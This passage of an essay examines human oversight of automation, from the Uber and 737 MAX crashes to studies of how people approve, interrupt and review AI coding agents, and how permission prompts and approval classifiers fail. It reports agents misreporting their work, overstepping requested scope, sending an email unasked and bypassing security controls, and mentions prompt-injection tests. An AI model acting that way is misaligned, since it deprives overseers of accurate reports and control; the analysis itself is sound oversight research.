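Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" compares the human operator to the part of a car that crumples to protect its occupants. When a complex system fails, she argues, the nearest person can take the moral and legal blame despite having little control over what the system did. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Her main examples are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Public accounts of both focused on the operators' mistakes.

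The legal aftermath of the Tempe crash fits her argument well. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber had chosen to switch off the emergency braking, remove the second operator and rarely check the videos. The NTSB wrote that "humans are very poor at this task" of monitoring automation for failures. If so, a company that relies on one person to do it for hours should expect that person to fail sooner or later.

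But the operator in Tempe broke a clear rule by watching television, and she would probably have had time to brake if she had been watching the road. A court can hold her responsible for that without also holding her responsible for the car's faulty software. It is therefore more reasonable to object that Uber escaped prosecution than to object that she was prosecuted.

The MAX crashes are a harder test for Elish's argument, because those pilots had much less real control. Some early commentators blamed the pilots, and American and French investigators later complained that Ethiopia's final report included too little about the crew's performance. Yet most of the blame went to Boeing, which in 2021 agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge. The same system was involved in two crashes within five months, which made it difficult to treat either as one crew's mistake.

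Accident investigators also have a different job from prosecutors. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. Most of the findings in its reports on the Royal Majesty and the Uber car are about things other than the operator, and both reports criticize the companies at length.

Elish describes a real risk, but a few striking cases cannot establish how common it is. Estimating its frequency would take a survey of many accidents that compares how much control each operator had with the penalties that operators, managers and manufacturers received.

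## People approving and interrupting AI agents

Companies that run AI coding agents have a fuller record of overrides than accident investigators do, because their software can log each time a user approves or refuses an action or interrupts the agent. A coding agent writes and changes software. If a user asks it to fix a login page, it reads and edits the files, runs commands and tests the result, and it may work for a minute or an hour before reporting back.

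### Two ways to supervise a coding agent

Under management by consent, the agent shows the user any potentially damaging command in a permission prompt and waits for an answer. Alternatively, the user can turn on automatic approval and interrupt the agent when something looks wrong. She can then correct her instructions or finish the job by hand.

Interrupting an agent works only if the harm builds up slowly enough for the person supervising it to react. They may have several minutes to stop an agent that starts rewriting the wrong part of a program, but if it deletes a database, the data may be gone before they have finished reading the command.

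In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) found that besides approving and interrupting an agent's actions, developers set limits beforehand, plan the job with the agent, and review the result afterwards. A developer who rarely interrupts may still be supervising closely in these other ways.

### What experienced users do differently

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, compares new and experienced users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people with 750 sessions used it in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, which lasts until the agent finishes, asks a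 question or is interrupted by the user.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead step in when something goes wrong. The company takes this as a sign of "some form of active monitoring". If that is right, the power to interrupt an agent keeps people watching it.

Interruptions could also rise without anyone watching more closely. A user who approves each command can stop the agent by refusing one, but a user with automatic approval has to interrupt. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings pushed new users towards approving each action. People who disliked the agent may have given up before their 750th session, so new and experienced users may differ in more than experience.

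The reasons for interrupting are a better test. Anthropic had its AI model sort 500,000 interruptions by reason and published the most common causes.

| Why the user interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to do the next step personally | 7% |
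| The user had changed the requirements | 5% |

Only the first reason clearly involves judging the agent's work, and it combines catching a mistake with adding something the user forgot to mention. The second shows that somebody was looking at the screen, but a stalled agent is easy to notice. The last three, which total 19 per cent, have little to do with the agent's errors. The list leaves about a third of interruptions unexplained. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons as everyone else, they correct the agent or give it more information mid-run in about 3 turns out of 100.

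So some users are watching some of the time. But these records, like the MIT analysis of Autopilot disengagements, omit failures that nobody noticed, so they can't show how well people watch.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a check on Anthropic's figures from outside the company. It covers almost 18,000 sessions, about 69 per cent of them with Claude Code, from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. These developers interrupted 4.5 per cent of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. In another 45.7 per cent, about ten times as many, they objected after the agent had stopped, for instance by correcting it or reporting that something didn't work.

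That is a sensible way to supervise code, because the developer can rewrite it before anyone uses it. Most turns are also too short to be worth interrupting, since the median turn in Anthropic's data lasts about 45 seconds. But the longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes, and a developer who waits until the end of a run like that can't prevent a harmful command.

### Why people reject plans but approve commands

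According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for a whole job. Anthropic interprets the high approval rate as a sign that many people click through prompts by reflex.

A high approval rate is weak evidence by itself that a reviewer isn't reading the prompts. If one prompt in 200 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.5 per cent of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated reviewer at OpenAI that approves about 99 per cent of real requests but refused 90.3 per cent of the synthetic cases in which an agent overreached.

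A user may reject a plan that contains no mistake because they prefer another approach. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that people typically make most decisions about what to do, while the agent makes most decisions about how to do it. Users probably have firmer opinions about a plan than about one command within it.

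A plan is also easier to judge than a single command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that plans and side-by-side views of file changes give the reviewer the most information, but most prompts in use show only one line of raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, a few of which are also among the 80, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files.

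Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had become less careful over time, approving familiar prompts out of habit and skipping review under time pressure. Many users avoid the prompts altogether. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing permissions, many broad enough to cover almost anything, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks off.

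People who skim approval prompts may still be careful about other things. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Reviewing the code can miss the resulting harm, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code. Some of these developers were probably being reasonable, since one type of action could be as harmless as reading a file.

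Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than developers who knew of none. Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to be enough to make people read approval prompts, although the heaviest users may hear about more incidents.

### Dangerous commands planted among safe ones

To test whether people read permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they were told was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

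The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic's classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block an action, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two stopped a command, which is enough to calculate how often both did and how often neither did.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
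| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding a tester as a second check on the classifier would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands the classifier let through. They would have caught about 16 if their refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's, so the commands it missed were apparently hard for people to catch too.

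Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Even the early rate is about half that in the 1993 flight simulation, where people caught 33 per cent of failures when the automation's reliability was constant. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention the more prompts they see. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who had got through 50 prompts before seeing theirs may have been clicking quickly from the start.

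Anthropic had an interest in the result, which it published while announcing that the classifier would become the default, though the vendor ran the sessions. The testers worked in an environment built for the study. A developer whose own project is at risk has more reason to read a prompt and knows which files matter. The study counted only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the testers refused safe ones. It also tested only approval, and nobody could let the agent run and interrupt it.

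Because of these limits, 13.6 per cent is a poor estimate of how developers perform at work. The limits matter less for the comparison with the classifier, because developers would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match it.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own settings and an AI model graded the harm. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm in ordinary use.

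### Checking finished code

A user can also catch an agent's mistakes by checking what it produces. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In another two, it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, so it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

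In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, and the silent defect was that it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal the defect, but entering a charge and a refund of the same amount would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. The researchers traced how far each attempt got and found that most participants had tried to check the code.

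| How far the participant got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Only the first six cases look like plain neglect. In the largest group of misses, people did something that felt like checking but could not have exposed the fault, like the hourly position checks on the Royal Majesty. Some participants asked the agent to check its own code without saying what might be wrong with it.

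In 34 of the 43 misses (79 per cent), the participant rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was almost as high when participants missed a defect as when they fixed one. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they had fixed it. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of that difference arises because finding a defect takes time.

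Visible failures seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and some tasks were much harder than others, with success rates from 8 to 75 per cent. Over the whole experiment, people did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one. A brief effect is plausible, since a single success may restore trust, but it needs a larger test.

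Knowing how to program helped. The six beginners fixed about 17 per cent of silent defects, while the seven advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which casts some doubt on the idea that people learn to supervise agents simply by using them.

The tasks were short and had no real consequences, and one participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. The experiment also tested review after the event, so it does not directly measure how well people approve commands or interrupt a run.

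### Failures that are hard to interrupt

No comparable experiment measures how many failures people catch by interrupting, but several studies describe why catching them is difficult. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) points out that people have to find an agent's unwanted behaviour before they can react to it. The 12 experienced users interviewed for *From Watching to Steering* (2026) could follow what their agents were doing but had two problems that a stop button does not solve. They struggled to work out why something had gone wrong, and they wanted to redirect the agent at a particular step without losing the good work it had already done.

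Users' complaints give some idea of which failures they would notice. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 cases where an agent had carried out a task in a way its user didn't expect, which they sorted into 23 types. The most common, at 15.4 per cent, was an agent that kept running without making progress. Users can easily notice and interrupt this, and Anthropic similarly attributed 17 per cent of interruptions to a slow, stuck or overactive agent. In another 10.3 per cent of cases, the agent misreported what it had done, for example by listing a file as updated when it wasn't. A user who monitors the agent by reading its progress reports could easily miss this.

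Mittal and colleagues then asked 73 experienced users to rate a sample of the failures. Users tended to expect more serious types of failure to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 types). Serious failures that they expected to miss included bypassing a security control and taking a consequential step without asking. If these impressions are accurate, interrupting works better against less serious failures.

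People's ratings of how noticeable and serious a failure is may not be entirely accurate. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice and less serious than people who had only read about it. But someone who never noticed a failure would say they hadn't experienced it, so the ratings from experience come only from people who noticed it.

Permission prompts also fail to catch some problems. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked. If a user has allowed an agent to edit a project and it rewrites ten files instead of one, the extra edits don't trigger a prompt.

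People want to approve certain actions before an agent takes them. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use an agent for five everyday tasks. When the task was to write to a professor, the agent sent the email without showing it to the student first. All 20 objected, although most considered the message adequate or good. One acknowledged having told the agent to send it but still thought it should have waited. The students also rated how much they wanted the agent to check with them before acting. Their ratings averaged 4.65 out of 5 for the email and 2.40 for choosing which version of a graded assignment to submit.

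The assignment had higher stakes, but the agent only recommended a file and the student could check it. Pochampally and colleagues think the email was different because sending it couldn't be undone and another person would see it, but the two tasks differ in too many ways to be sure. The students were still content to let the agent act alone most of the time, which suggests that an agent could ask far less often without making people feel they had lost control.

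### Software that approves on the user's behalf

AI companies have started to let software approve agents' commands. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made its classifier for approving commands the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October, it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that allows read-only actions, as well as edits inside the project, which the user can review later. A classifier checks all other actions against what the user asked for. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so a persuasive one can't influence the decision. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user for approval.

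An automated reviewer removes nearly all of the interruptions. Trębacz and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's own use in which an agent takes 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stay inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can do little harm. The other 720 would each have produced a prompt, but the reviewer refuses only 7 of them. The agent finds another way in 4 of those cases, and the user is asked about the other 3. Cursor, another maker of coding tools, reports that its automated mode interrupts the user in only about 7 per cent of conversations.

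A person who sees 3 prompts instead of 720 has more time for each, and more reason to think that something is wrong. That might restore the attention that the testers lost after 50 prompts. But when prompts are rare, the user could equally be busy with something else and unfamiliar with what the agent has been doing, as Bainbridge feared for plant operators. None of these studies tested which effect is stronger.

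The user still has to decide what to hand over, judge the plan and check the result. There may also be more to check, because Anthropic says teams using automated approval submit about 25 per cent more sets of code changes. If reviewers have no extra hours, each set gets a fifth less review time. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* missed most silent defects even with the code in front of them.

The classifier also let through 17 per cent, or about 9, of 52 dangerous actions that agents had actually attempted at Anthropic. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. It wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, it might treat a request to tidy up some work as consent to overwrite the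 work's history.

A developer has an advantage here because she knows what she meant. The paid testers had little chance to use it because they had no project of their own. Some of the 52 actions were in the sample because an employee had refused them, so people do sometimes stop a dangerous command at work. Anthropic accepts that the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

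The developer Simon Willison considers automated approval better than constant prompts, but points to the 11 per cent of planted commands that it missed. He worries most about prompt injection, in which somebody hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned an outside test in which none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its latest models with automated approval on. The attacks used only 72 different scenarios, so the result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 4 per cent on new scenarios. Trębacz and colleagues warn that OpenAI's reviewer does not guarantee security either, and that nobody should rely on it against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

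Since most operators keep to one level of automation, the default largely determines who approves actions. In Cursor, the approval prompt includes a pre-ticked box that turns on automated approval when the user runs the command, according to a support answer in *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*. A person who approves prompts without reading them could therefore turn on automated approval without noticing.

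### Whether overseeing wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" by weakening her skills as well as her attention. They extend Bainbridge's argument about fading skills to critical thinking, since someone who supervises an agent all day gets less practice at the reasoning she needs to judge its work. Beginners are worse off, because they may never acquire the skill.

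Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that Bainbridge's process plants didn't have. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems by whether people approve of the output. If a tired supervisor approves a smooth summary without checking it, and the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour output that is easy to approve, and the next supervisor will find it harder to stay critical. They present this as a risk and report no measurements of it in a deployed agent.

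The evidence for lasting harm is thin. Much of the evidence cited concerns people using AI for other purposes, such as a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with its help. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent among the paid testers happened within a session, so it could be temporary fatigue. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people improved, fixing 28 per cent of silent defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second. They checked no more often, but their checks were better targeted. Between the rounds, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had performed. Supervisors may therefore get better if somebody tells them what they missed, which rarely happens with a silent failure at work. Familiarity with the tasks could also explain some of the gain.

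Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies.

| Remedy | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The supervisor records her own view before seeing the agent's, or answers a question about what the approval assumes |
| Better-designed decisions | The agent asks only about actions that need judgement, and presents related changes together |
| Monitoring the supervisor | The employer plants known errors, or tracks whether reviews are getting shorter |
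| Training | The supervisor regularly does the work without AI, and learns to recognize when her attention is slipping |
| Scheduling | Breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts |
| Role design | The supervisor has the right expertise, doesn't benefit from approving, and has no target for volume |

Some of these conflict unless the employer is selective. Adding a question to all 720 prompts in OpenAI's example would make approval fatigue worse, but adding one only for the few actions that nobody can undo would take little extra effort. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions taken through its public programming interface appeared to be irreversible, so agents could reserve their questions for about 8 actions in 1,000, provided those actions could be identified.

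Planting errors is the most promising way to find out whether a supervisor is reading, and a few are enough. If five are planted, a supervisor who normally catches 80 per cent of errors has about a 94 per cent chance of catching at least three, while one who catches 13.6 per cent, as the paid testers did, has about a 2 per cent chance. An employer could then offer a break or more training. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge performance. Supervisors might also learn to spot only the planted errors.

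One of the three objections they consider is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorize actions whose consequences are still to be foreseen, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. They agree that tools help, but argue that no display can relieve a user's fatigue or supply the knowledge an inexperienced user needs to understand it.

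The last objection is that well-aligned AI, which reliably does what people want, will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that no such system exists yet, and that training on people's approval can't produce one if those people have stopped checking. This reply works well against anyone who wants to abandon oversight, but less well against a company that only replaces permission prompts with a classifier, because even an imperfect classifier can do better than people who approved the prompts without checking.
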